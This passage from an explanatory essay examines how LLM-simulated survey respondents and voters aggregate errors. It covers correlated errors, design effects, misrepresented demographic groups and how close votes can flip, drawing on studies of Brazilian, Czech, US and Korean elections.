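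Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open-weight models, on the choices of half the participants. Each training prompt gave a person's characteristics, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, along with the two proposals and the person's choice. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. Llama 2 7B was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were each right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

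The models did better than a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that people on the left always prefer proposals from Lula's programme and people on the right always prefer those from Bolsonaro's, so it makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate. In those cases, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

This shows that the models learned more than party lines, but not necessarily anything about individuals. Some proposals are popular with nearly everyone, and a model can learn which ones from other participants' choices. The bundle rule doesn't account for popularity. A benchmark that is harder to beat would predict that everyone chooses the more popular proposal in each pair, much like the item-mean baseline that Ahn and colleagues used for digital twins.

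To measure collective preferences, Gudiño and colleagues calculated each proposal's win rate, the fraction of its comparisons that it won. They checked how closely the win rates in a random sample of participants followed those of all 267, using R², the squared correlation across proposals. Then they fine-tuned a model on only that sample and added its predictions for a further 20% of the people outside the sample.

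With 5% of the participants, or about 13 people, the sample alone reached an R² of about 30%. Adding the model's predictions raised this to about 75%. With 25% of the participants, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. Gudiño and colleagues claim an improvement only for samples of less than about 30% of the participants. The gains were larger when the model predicted further choices by people already in the sample, probably because it could then use some of each person's own choices as well as demographic facts.

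Small samples benefit most from the model's predictions because their standard errors are larger. In a 5% sample, each proposal appears in about 13 comparisons, so chance can easily move its win rate by 14 points. Even a model that is often wrong can reduce that much noise if its errors partly cancel. In a 50% sample, each proposal appears in about 130 comparisons, and chance moves the win rate by only about 4 points. There, the predictions have much less noise to remove, but any systematic bias in them remains.

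The R² doesn't show how accurate the win rates are. If a model flipped every choice at random with probability 0.3, a win rate of 80% would become 62% and one of 20% would become 38%. All the win rates would move toward 50% by the same proportion, so the correlation would stay perfect apart from chance variation. A high R² is good evidence that the estimates put the proposals in roughly the right order, which may be enough for someone setting priorities, but not that 80% of people would prefer a given proposal.

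Some models in the study often changed their answer when the two proposals swapped places, which bears on whether the models' errors are independent. Such errors can cancel if a researcher presents each pair in both orders, as Gudiño and colleagues did in training.

They also combined the six models by taking the majority prediction for each choice. If six models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right about 84% of the time. But the combined predictions estimated the win rates no better than single models did. This suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes, though the evidence is indirect because better individual predictions don't guarantee better estimates of win rates. The models were also less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education.

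The study's population is its 267 volunteers, who were disproportionately left-wing, not Brazil's electorate. The models are also old by 2026 standards. Neither point undermines the finding that imperfect predictions can improve an estimate from a very small sample.

### Pooling probabilities in a Czech election

Simulations can also give each person a probability of voting for each party instead of a single vote. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election using the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. Each prompt, written in Czech, gave ten facts about the person, including age, education, district, household income and interest in politics. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1, returned the probability that the person voted and the probability that, if they did, they chose each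 party.

Neruda and colleagues pooled these probabilities by what they call soft voting. A person's contribution to a party is

P(voted) × P(party, if voted),

and a party's simulated share is the sum of its contributions divided by the sum for all parties. Someone with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of then choosing the party ANO adds 0.4 of a vote to its total.

Pooling the probabilities, as Argyle and colleagues did when they averaged GPT-3's, avoids the exaggerated majorities that come from giving everyone with the same profile the most likely answer. It also removes the noise of drawing votes at random, but with 3,880 people that noise is at most 0.8 percentage points. Pooling can't correct probabilities that are wrong. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the respondents no chance of having voted, so they contributed nothing to its result.

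The best models missed the parties' official vote shares by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, which Neruda and colleagues consider comparable to good pre-election polls. Many of the parties in that average were small. If the average covers all nine categories in the simulation, the errors add up to 22.5 points, so about 11% of the vote went to the wrong party.

Neruda and colleagues state that their method "does not require individual accuracy", but does require individual errors to be sufficiently uncorrelated. They cite a benchmark in which language models got only 30% to 40% of individual answers in sociological surveys right, and argue that averaging over thousands of profiles removes the random part of such errors. They acknowledge that a systematic bias could remain after averaging without being visible in the total. The survey asked respondents which party they had chosen,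 but the paper doesn't report how often the simulation assigned that party a high probability.

It is hard to tell how much the individual errors cancelled. The election predates the models' training cutoffs, and when Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, it was off by only 0.5 points on average. The models may therefore have applied a memorised result to the profiles, with small adjustments for age or education, rather than made thousands of independent errors that averaged out.

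The profiles add information that the direct answer lacks, though it is also about groups. They allow estimates for regions and comparisons between kinds of voters, and the simulated support for different parties reproduced the two main blocs of Czech politics.

### From the total to a named person

The standard error of an average rises as the group gets smaller. If individual errors are 30 points and meet all the conditions, the average is typically off by 0.3 points for 10,000 people, 3 points for a district of 100 and 10 points for a street of nine. For one person, the error is the full 30 points. Cancellation can therefore justify an estimate of the total, and less precise estimates for large groups within it, but it gives no information about any named person.

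How much a simulated vote reveals about a person depends on the individual error rate. If 60% of people really vote yes and the simulation randomly flips 15% of votes, about 89% of the simulated yes voters really are yes voters. If it flips 45%, only about 65% are. Someone who knows only that the errors roughly cancelled can't tell these cases apart.

Neruda and colleagues therefore say that their method is not for predicting individuals. Gudiño and colleagues, by contrast, envision agents that could one day vote on a citizen's behalf, although the researchers consider current models unready for that. The best model in their study chose the wrong proposal in about 23% of pairs. An agent that made such errors would cast votes against its citizen's preferences, even if another citizen's agent made the opposite errors and the proposals' win rates were correct.

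## When errors share a direction and fall on particular groups

One model usually answers for every simulated person, so the errors in their answers are unlikely to be independent. Even a weak correlation between these errors limits how much adding more simulated people can improve accuracy. If the shared error falls mainly on one group, that group's result can be badly wrong while the overall result is right.

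### How many independent errors a simulation contains

Suppose each of n simulated people has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the sum is nσ² plus rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With independent errors, only σ²/n would remain. The average is therefore as accurate as one from a smaller number of people whose errors are independent:

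effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Personas | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |

If the personas' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, an average of 1,000 personas is about as accurate as an average of 20 with independent errors, and so is an average of 10,000. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 1,000 personas is typically off by 6.8 points, compared with 0.9 points if the errors were independent. Using 10,000 personas reduces the typical error only to 6.7 points.

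If judgments have a correlation of r, no number of them can match more than 1/r independent judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of correlated judgments needed to match a given number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, it takes 19 correlated judgments to match 10 independent ones, 57 to match 15, and 361 to match 19, and no number is enough to match 20.

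Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)r the design effect. Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters, such as neighbours, who tend to resemble each other. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same writer, which may be similarly easy or hard for a model to classify. There, a design effect of 1.5 widens a confidence interval by about 22%. In the example with 1,000 personas, the design effect is 51, and the interval is seven times as wide.

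Averaging over more people reduces error only up to a limit, because part of each person's error is shared by everyone. Averaging largely cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part. If individual errors have standard deviation σ and correlation r, the shared part has variance rσ². With σ at 30 points and r at 0.05, that is a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. In any single simulation, the shared part acts as a constant bias.

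Polls of real people can have a similar problem if willingness to respond is related to how people vote. If a poll reaches a fraction f of the population, and the correlation between responding and voting for a given candidate is ρ, the poll is no more accurate than a random sample of about f/ρ² people. In a state of ten million voters, a poll of 5,000 with a ρ of 0.005 has an effective sample size of at most about 20. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to a large survey from the 2024 US presidential election, and finds that the effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than the actual one in the biggest states.

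### Why personas answered by one model share errors

Suchecki and Florès's comparison with 14,000 Europeans allows a rough estimate of r, the correlation between errors. On 15 questions, the simulated average differed from the average of the matched people by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Judging from the variances and correlations in the paper, individual errors varied around these shifts by a little over one standard deviation. This puts r at about 0.15 for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT-5-mini. On a typical question, 14,000 simulated people estimate the average about as well as five to seven would if their errors were the same size but independent.

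Using both models wouldn't help much, because their averages shifted in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. Compared with the real respondents, both simulated populations were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change, more supportive of redistribution and less religious. The most extreme case was interest in politics, where about 33% of the real respondents called themselves "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. One in five real respondents was not interested at all, but only about one in a thousand simulated ones was.

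Some of this comes from how models generate answers. A model can give its most likely answer nearly every time, even when it can describe how common each answer should be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked it 20 survey questions, each with five answer options, 50 times for each of five personas. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same.

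If the people who fit a persona would split 70 to 30 on a question and the model always gives the majority answer, all its errors go in the same direction. The same can happen for every other persona with the same majority answer.

Jang and colleagues measured the effect on totals using 100 personas and 100 questions. On average, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the human survey's distribution. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each question didn't improve the match. When they instead asked GPT-4o to describe the population's answers directly, only 22% would have had to change. Like Doudkin's comparison, this suggests that a model can have better information about a population than its simulations of individual members show.

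The problem seems to get worse with instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Jang and colleagues gave three small models explicit target distributions, such as 70% of one answer and 30% of another. The versions without instruction tuning missed the targets by 19% to 20% on average, and the tuned versions missed them by 34% to 54%. One of the models did not get worse after further training on computer code without instruction tuning. Researchers normally use tuned models for simulations because these models answer in the requested format.

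Some of the shared error also comes from the prompt, because an error caused by the prompt's layout can affect every persona that gets the same layout. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona from one simulated person to the next, the share of answers that would have had to change fell from 46% to 36%. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became more like the real ones.

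Models also rely too heavily on a persona's attributes. Suchecki and Florès estimated the variance in answers that these attributes account for, divided by the total variance among real people. The result was 0.19 for the real people, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. On whether children should learn obedience, it was 1.22 for each model, so the attributes alone produced more variance in the model's answers than the real people showed in total. Most of this variance in GPT-5-mini's answers came from how much the persona valued following rules.

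People who value rules may well favour obedience, but they also differ for reasons the persona leaves out. A model that exaggerates the link shifts its predictions for all of them towards obedience. It shifts predictions for people who don't value rules the other way, so the overall average may hardly change. Labels can also produce shared errors, as when the country-level assumption that Wang described leads to the same error for people from the same country.

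Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, say that models tend to act like an "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compare their results with real data, but fewer than half assess how much behaviour varies. Of those that do, most found less variation than among humans. Wu and colleagues don't think every use requires accurate individuals. Thomas Schelling's classic model of segregation, for example, produces segregated neighbourhoods even though its residents all follow the same simple rule. But when a simulation has too little variation, they recommend limiting its claims to qualitative patterns in the group.

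### Errors written into the personas

A simulation can also have a shared error before anyone asks it a question. The election simulations by Li and colleagues isolate this source fairly well, because the simulated voters' census facts stayed the same and only the model-written part of their personas grew.

There were four kinds of persona. The simplest contained only census facts. In the second, a language model added details such as education and occupation, mostly by choosing from census categories. The third also had subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure interests, and the fourth was a free-form description. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast their votes.

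The census-only personas came closest to the actual results in 2024. Chance can't explain the leftward drift that ended in a Democratic sweep. With 1,000 personas per state, random variation in a state's vote share is typically no more than 1.6 points, but the sweep included states that Donald Trump had won by more than 40 points. The additional simulated voters repeated the same error because their personas all came from the same source.

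Li and colleagues found the same drift for 2016 and 2020, although the results of those elections were probably in the model's training data. They also had each of six open models answer for personas that the others had written, and the pattern persisted. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned right, so the direction of the error depends on the model. Instructions to be neutral made no substantial difference.

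The model-written descriptions were markedly positive. They often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that this tone contributes to the drift, but they didn't vary it separately. The model also wrote some of the personas' political affiliations, which could cause drift more directly. If it makes too many personas Democrats, even a perfect simulation of how they would vote will overstate support for the Democratic candidate.

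The drift also appeared outside elections, where simulated people given more model-written content increasingly preferred environmentally friendly cars to cheaper ones, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the added text changed preferences but not which version was closer to real people's preferences.

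Unlike the interviews that Park and colleagues used, these details made the personas longer without adding information about any real person.

### A correct total with a misrepresented minority

Errors that lean one way within a group can cancel out with opposite errors elsewhere in the population. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposal, and 100 of them belong to a minority that strongly supports it.

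| Group | People | Really in favour | Simulated in favour | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) | −20 points |
| Everyone else | 900 | 405 (45%) | 425 (47.2%) | +2.2 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 485 (48.5%) | 485 (48.5%) | 0 |

The simulation loses 20 yes votes in the minority and gains 20 in the majority. The total is exactly right, and the majority's figure is close enough that few people would question it. But the simulated gap between the two groups is 13 points, while the real gap is 35.

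Individual accuracy may not reveal the problem either. If those 40 votes are the only errors, the simulation correctly predicts the votes of 96% of people. Its accuracy is 98% for the majority and 80% for the minority, but the minority is too small to affect the overall figure much.

If a group makes up a fraction w of the population and its share is off by e points, an opposite error of we/(1 − w) points among everyone else will cancel it out in the aggregate. For a group that is 1% of the population, an error of about 0.2 points among everyone else is enough to hide an error of 20 points in the group.

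Smaller groups are also harder to check. A human survey of 1,000 people would include about 100 members of the minority in the table and estimate their support to within about 4 points, close enough to detect a 20-point error. The same survey would include only ten members of a 1% group, and its estimate of their support would typically be off by about 13 points.

### Group errors in three US elections

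Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for errors of this kind in simulations of the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. They used every ANES respondent who had complete data and had reported voting for one of the two main candidates, which gave them 3,793 people for 2012, 1,978 for 2016 and 5,141 for 2020. Each profile stated the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party identification, which would have made the task much easier.

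Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each predicted every person's vote five times, and the majority of the five became the simulated vote. For each group of at least 30 people, Qi and colleagues then calculated

group error = |simulated Democratic share − reported Democratic share|.

Both shares cover the same respondents. Qi and colleagues call a group misrepresented if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the shares excludes zero. Their main measure of fairness is the largest group error.

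The next table shows the signed difference for two large groups. A negative number means the simulation has too few Democratic votes. The figures for all voters are unsigned and come from one prediction per person.

| | Claude 2012 | Claude 2016 | Claude 2020 | Llama 2012 | Llama 2016 | Llama 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| At most high school | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |
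| All voters (size of error) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Individual accuracy | 82% | 83% | 85% | 80% | 83% | 86% |

Claude's result for 2016 closely resembles the invented example. Its Democratic share was 9.4 points too low among men and 8.6 points too high among women, but these errors almost cancelled out, so its overall share was off by 0.1 points. Its share among women was also too high in 2012, by 3.3 points, and in 2020, by 3.5 points. The intervals for both genders excluded zero in all three elections.

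In 2020, Claude's simulated gender gap was 3.6 times the real one (95% interval 2.6 to 6.4). Together with the errors for men and women, this implies a real gap of about 5 or 6 points and a simulated one of about 20. Llama's simulated gap was 2.3 times the real one (1.8 to 3.9). Both models got the direction of the gap right but greatly exaggerated its size. Claude also exaggerated differences by education, by a factor of 1.3 (1.2 to 1.5).

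The largest error for a racial group in 2020 was for Native Americans, whose Democratic share Claude overestimated by 13.5 points and Llama by 13.6. Both intervals exclude zero, but each estimate is based on only 89 people. With the formula Qi and colleagues used, an interval for that many people must extend at least 7 points in each direction. The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both were compared with the same people's reported votes. If those people were unusually Republican for Native American voters, both models would seem to have the same bias.

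Even if this error is real, it would be very hard to notice in the total, because it amounts to about 12 votes out of 5,141, or 0.2 percentage points.

Errors for racial groups were less consistent than those for gender and education. For Black voters, both models were within 1 point in 2020. In 2016, Claude had no statistically clear error for any racial group. Published figures on how each group voted may have been in the training data, so an accurate result for a group could partly reflect recall.

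Dividing the groups further produced larger errors. In Llama's simulation of 2012, the Democratic share was 15.4 points too low among 266 Hispanic men and 21.6 points too low among 208 Hispanic voters with at most a high school education. Smaller groups have larger errors by chance, so Qi and colleagues shuffled gender within each racial group 1,000 times to see how large the worst error would be if errors were unrelated to gender. Claude's actual worst error was clearly larger than this in 2012 and 2016 but not in 2020, and Llama's was clearly larger only in 2016.

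### What happens when the profile leaves out a label

To find out where the group errors came from, Qi and colleagues first gave the models profiles containing a single fact. When the profile stated only gender, Claude assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other in all 20 repetitions. The resulting gender gap was 18 times the real one. The other facts in a full profile reduced this stereotype but didn't eliminate it.

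They then removed one fact at a time from the full profiles for 2020 and measured the errors for the groups defined by that fact. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Model | Fact removed | Change in largest group error | Change in mean group error | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Race | +6.1 (−5.0 to +15.3) | +1.8 (+0.4 to +4.3) | −0.5 |
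| Claude | Gender | −4.5 (−5.4 to −3.6) | −1.8 (−3.1 to −0.4) | −0.4 |
| Claude | Education | −7.0 (−10.0 to −2.7) | −2.7 (−3.6 to −1.2) | +0.2 |
| Llama | Race | −1.3 (−5.4 to +5.8) | +2.0 (0.0 to +3.1) | 0.0 |
| Llama | Gender | −1.1 (−1.6 to −0.5) | −1.5 (−2.6 to +0.1) | +0.4 |
| Llama | Education | +0.9 (−5.0 to +6.7) | −0.1 (−1.7 to +1.6) | +1.1 |

Removing gender cut the largest error between men and women by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. Claude's simulated gender gap fell from 3.6 to 1.3 times the real one. Removing education cut Claude's largest education error by 64% but made no clear difference for Llama.

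Removing race had the opposite effect, increasing the mean error across racial groups by just over 40% for both models. Claude's Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the real figure to 18.5 points below it. Black and white Americans vote very differently even when their recorded age, education and ideology are the same, so a profile without race omits information that helps predict their vote. Men and women differ much less, and the models gave gender too much weight, so they did better without it.

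Whether demographic labels make a simulation fairer depends on whether the model's exaggeration of a label does more harm than losing the real information in it. Finding out requires human data for each group. Individual accuracy alone would not help a developer choose between profiles, since none of the removals lowered it significantly.

### Why repeated queries and fairness instructions didn't help

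Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer is a common way to reduce random errors. If a model were wrong 15% of the time for every voter, independently on each attempt, taking the majority of five attempts would raise its accuracy from 85% to 97.3%. But in 2020, Claude's accuracy rose only from 84.7% to 84.8%, and Llama's from 85.1% to 85.8%.

Claude predicted the same vote all five times for more than 99% of people, and Llama did for 84% to 90%. When they were wrong about someone, they were usually wrong every time. Going from one attempt to five did not change the largest error for a racial group by a statistically clear amount for either model in any election. Averaging the five predictions as probabilities, instead of taking the majority, changed group errors by at most 1.5 points.

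*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports similar redundancy in a different task, where models rated the same item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten to twenty ratings raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. Asking one model about the same item repeatedly should produce more similar errors than asking it about different people, so this degree of redundancy is probably near the extreme.

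Qi and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair. In one instruction, they told the model to consider individual factors such as ideology and not to under-represent the voting preferences of the person's racial or ethnic community. With this instruction, Claude's largest error for a racial group rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 points in 2020, even though accuracy rose slightly in both years.

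Claude already overestimated the Democratic vote share among Native Americans, and the instruction raised its estimate further. The instruction is based on the assumption that a racial group has a shared preference and that the model gives it too little weight. A fair simulation has to reproduce each group's actual vote share. Those shares differ, so it's also wrong to aim for similar treatment of different groups here, although methods for making hiring decisions fairer often do.

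A longer prompt that separated individual factors from community representation also failed to reduce Claude's racial errors. It helped Llama in 2012 and 2016, when Llama's whole electorate was too Republican, because it moved nearly everyone toward the Democrats. The overall error fell from 8.3 to 1.9 points in 2012 and from 4.7 to 0.4 in 2016, and the largest gender and education errors fell too. But Llama's Democratic share among men and less educated voters was still 5 to 12 points too low.

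The last method changed Llama's internal activity while it produced an answer. Qi and colleagues found a direction in that activity that distinguished profiles of white voters from those of other voters, and added it for every profile. In 2020, this moved 315 votes to the Democrat and 52 to the Republican. The overall error rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points and the largest gender error from 5.2 to 10.1, while individual accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

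## When a close vote turns on a few misrepresented people

Each voter a simulation gets wrong shifts the simulated vote share a little, but the winner changes only once the errors reach a certain size. A three-point error hardly matters in an estimate of public opinion, but it can make the losing side win a close vote.

### Net error and the winning margin

Suppose a fraction p of n people would vote yes in a referendum, and p is more than one half. The simulation names the wrong winner when its net error, after false yeses and false noes have offset each other, exceeds the yes side's lead over one half:

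(false no − false yes) / n > p − 1/2.

The right-hand side is half the winning margin because each yes vote that becomes a no changes the margin by two. With 510 yes votes and 490 no votes, the margin is 20 votes, and a net loss of 11 yes votes reverses the result. If the simulation makes 80 false yeses and 89 false noes, yes wins 501 to 499. With two more false noes, yes loses 499 to 501. The simulation is about 83% accurate in both cases.

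Suppose the simulation flips each vote with 15% probability. Random flips pull both sides toward 50%, so a real yes share of 51% becomes 50.7% on average. Among 1,000 voters, simulated yes votes average 507, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 11. A tie is 0.6 standard deviations away, so the wrong side wins the simulated vote about 27% of the time. Among 100,000 voters, a tie is more than six standard deviations away, and the wrong side almost never wins.

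The result is different if the simulation mispredicts 18% of the yes voters and 12% of the no voters. Its accuracy is still about 85%, but for every 100 people it counts 9.2 yes voters as no and only 5.9 no voters as yes. This lowers the yes share from 51% to 47.7%.

| Voters | Chance of the wrong winner, 15% of each side misread | Chance of the wrong winner, 18% of yes and 12% of no voters misread |
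| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 42% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | Under one in a billion | Over 99.99% |

These figures assume that a coin toss settles ties. Adding voters lowers the chance of picking the wrong winner when the flips are random, but raises it when the errors lean far enough toward the losing side.

The lean can be very slight. If the simulation misreads 14% of the no voters, the expected result reverses once it misreads more than 15.4% of the yes voters. Telling these two error rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 5,000 people on each side whose real votes are known.

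### Five Korean elections

In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) simulated South Korean elections with 5,000 voters each. Kang took each voter's demographic details from a census sample and assigned a political orientation based on survey data. The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then chose a candidate or party for each voter.

| Election | Real lead of the winner | Simulated lead of the real winner | Average error in vote shares | Winner |
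| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 presidential | 17.1 | 43.9 | 13.3 | Right |
| 2020 general | 8.3 | −0.9 | 5.3 | Wrong |
| 2022 presidential | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 | Right |
| 2024 general | 5.5 | −3.0 | 4.4 | Wrong |
| 2025 presidential | 8.3 | 22.6 | 7.1 | Right |

The numbers are percentage points. The simulated vote shares were least accurate in 2017, when the simulated winner was correct, and more accurate in the two elections where the simulated winner was wrong. In all five elections, the error in the simulated lead was larger than the real lead, so the direction of the error determined the simulated winner. The error favoured the real winner in the three presidential elections and the real loser in the two general elections.

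In 2022, the simulation overstated the winner's lead by four points in a race decided by 0.7 points. An error of the same size in the other direction would have led it to predict a win for his opponent. The result looks like the best of the five because the simulation picked the winner and came within 2.1 points on average.

More accurate vote shares also didn't lead to more correct predictions of the winner. Kang tested two models on these elections with only an instruction to act as a Korean voter. The average error was 36.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the full method, but both approaches predicted the right winner in seven of ten simulations. The bare prompt mostly produced progressive landslides, which matched the actual winner whenever a progressive won.

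A simulation can predict the wrong winner with a small standard error. For the 2025 election, another model, EXAONE-4.0-32B, gave the conservative candidate Kim Moon-soo 58.4% of the vote, although he lost. With 5,000 simulated voters, that is about 12 standard errors above 50%. The standard error measures only chance variation among the simulated voters, not the model's bias.

### The pivotal voter

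A voter is pivotal if changing their ballot would change the outcome. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) explains that Penrose defined a citizen's voting power as the probability of being pivotal when everyone else votes at random.

In a committee of five, a member is pivotal when the other four split two against two. If those four choose independently and are equally likely to pick either side, they can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and six of these are even splits. The member's chance of being pivotal is therefore 6/16, or 0.375. For any odd number of voters n,

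P(pivotal) = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C is the number of ways to choose half of the other voters. With 101 voters, the chance is about 0.08. For larger electorates it is close to √(2/(πn)), or about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters.

If a digital representative gets one member's ballot wrong and every other ballot is right, this is also the chance that the error changes the decision. Under these assumptions, a single wrong ballot would change more than a third of a five-person committee's decisions.

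The chance that misrepresenting one person changes the result depends on the voting rule as well as the number of voters. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) gives the example of a council whose four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three members make a majority, so the fourth member's votes never change the outcome. A digital representative could misreport that member's view every time without affecting any decision.

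In a simulation, many ballots are wrong at once. If the real votes are coin flips and the simulation gets 15% of them wrong at random, it reverses about 22% of decisions in a committee of five and about 25% in a very large electorate. Adding voters doesn't help here, unlike in the example with 51% support, because the margin, as a share of the vote, shrinks as fast as the random error does.

### How close real elections are

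Assuming that voters flip coins makes large elections seem much closer than they are. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx point out that with a million random voters, the standard deviation of the margin would be only 0.1 percentage points. Actual margins in large elections are usually far wider, so a single vote is less likely to be pivotal than the formula implies.

The alternative is to estimate how often elections come close to a tie. If V is the difference between the two candidates' vote shares, and f(0) is the probability density of V at zero, then

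P(pivotal) ≈ f(0) / n.

Exact ties are too rare to count directly. Over a century, the United States held about 20,000 contested elections to the House of Representatives. None was tied, but about 500, or 2.5%, had a margin of less than 1,000 votes. Dividing that 2.5% by the 2,000-vote range (1,000 in either direction) gives a chance of about 1 in 80,000 of casting a pivotal vote. In a district with 200,000 voters, the coin-flip formula would give 1 in 560.

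*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-flip model on US and European elections and rejected it. The chance of being pivotal fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, not 1/√n. For a particular election, Gelman and colleagues prefer estimates based on forecasts or on variations of the actual result to any general formula.

Gelman and colleagues also mention a simple extension of the coin-flip model, in which each voter supports a party with a probability p that nobody knows in advance, for example one with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. They consider this too limited to describe real elections, but it shows how much the choice of model matters for a simulation. In an electorate of a million, it lowers a voter's chance of being pivotal from 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 125,000. Randomly flipping 15% of the votes reverses only about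 0.3% of elections under this model, compared with 25% under coin-flip voting.

If a simulation has a directional error and always understates one party's vote by 3 points, it still predicts the wrong winner whenever that party actually gets between 50% and 53%. In this model, that happens in about 23% of elections, whether there are ten thousand voters or ten million.

The objection also matters little for small groups. In a committee of five, uncertainty about p only lowers a voter's chance of being pivotal from 0.375 to about 0.37. With 101 voters, the chance falls from 0.08 to 0.06. Under either model, misrepresenting one person could therefore realistically change a committee's decision, but would almost never change the result of a national election.

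### Voters who could go either way

Close elections often depend on people without a firm preference, who may also be the people a simulation most often gets wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 voters are firmly for a proposal, 400 are firmly against it, and the other 200 would split 110 to 90 in favour. The proposal passes by 510 to 490. A simulation that is right about all the committed voters and guesses at random for the rest is right about 90% of people, but has about an even chance of predicting the wrong winner. If it instead gives each undecided voter a 60% chance of voting no, its accuracy is still almost 90%, but the proposal fails in the simulation by about 480 to 520.

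Misreading a partisan changes the simulated vote count as much as misreading an undecided voter, but when a simulation rarely misreads partisans, those errors can't add up to much. Undecided voters' profiles give little indication of how they would vote, so the model's assumptions about people like them can affect its predictions for the whole group.

The best evidence that such voters are harder to simulate is still the GPT-3 study by Argyle and colleagues, where agreement was nearly perfect for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for pure independents. Part of that gap arose because the prompts gave each person's party. Independents aren't necessarily undecided, because they can reject both parties and still have a firm view of the candidates. The agreement figures also don't show whether the errors favoured one candidate or cancelled out.

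Later simulations add little evidence about individual accuracy. Qi and colleagues broke their errors down by race, gender, age and education, but not by partisanship. Kang's simulated voters don't correspond to real people, so nobody can check their votes one by one.

Kang's results show how much a model's treatment of moderates can matter. Following Gallup's polling, Kang made 48% of the simulated voters moderates (a figure that includes people who answered "don't know"). In the first version of the simulation, 97% of them voted for progressive candidates. Kang then rewrote the prompt to describe moderates as about equally likely to support either side. Across ten simulations with the new prompt, the progressive share among moderates averaged 59% and ranged from 28% to 95%, which Kang describes as a roughly even split. An even split would be weak evidence of accuracy anyway, because the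 prompt suggested it.

In the simulated 2025 election, 74% of Qwen's moderates voted for the progressive candidate, Lee Jae-myung, but only 32% of EXAONE's did. Moderates made up 48% of the electorate, so this difference changes Lee's total share by about 20 points. His simulated share was 61.3% with Qwen and 41.6% with EXAONE, also a difference of about 20 points. The moderates' votes can therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two models' results, including the different winners.

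*General Decision Models* (2026) contains a similar sign of a lean in Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, liberal Republicans defected to Kamala Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats defected to Donald Trump. The study doesn't compare these rates with how such people actually voted.

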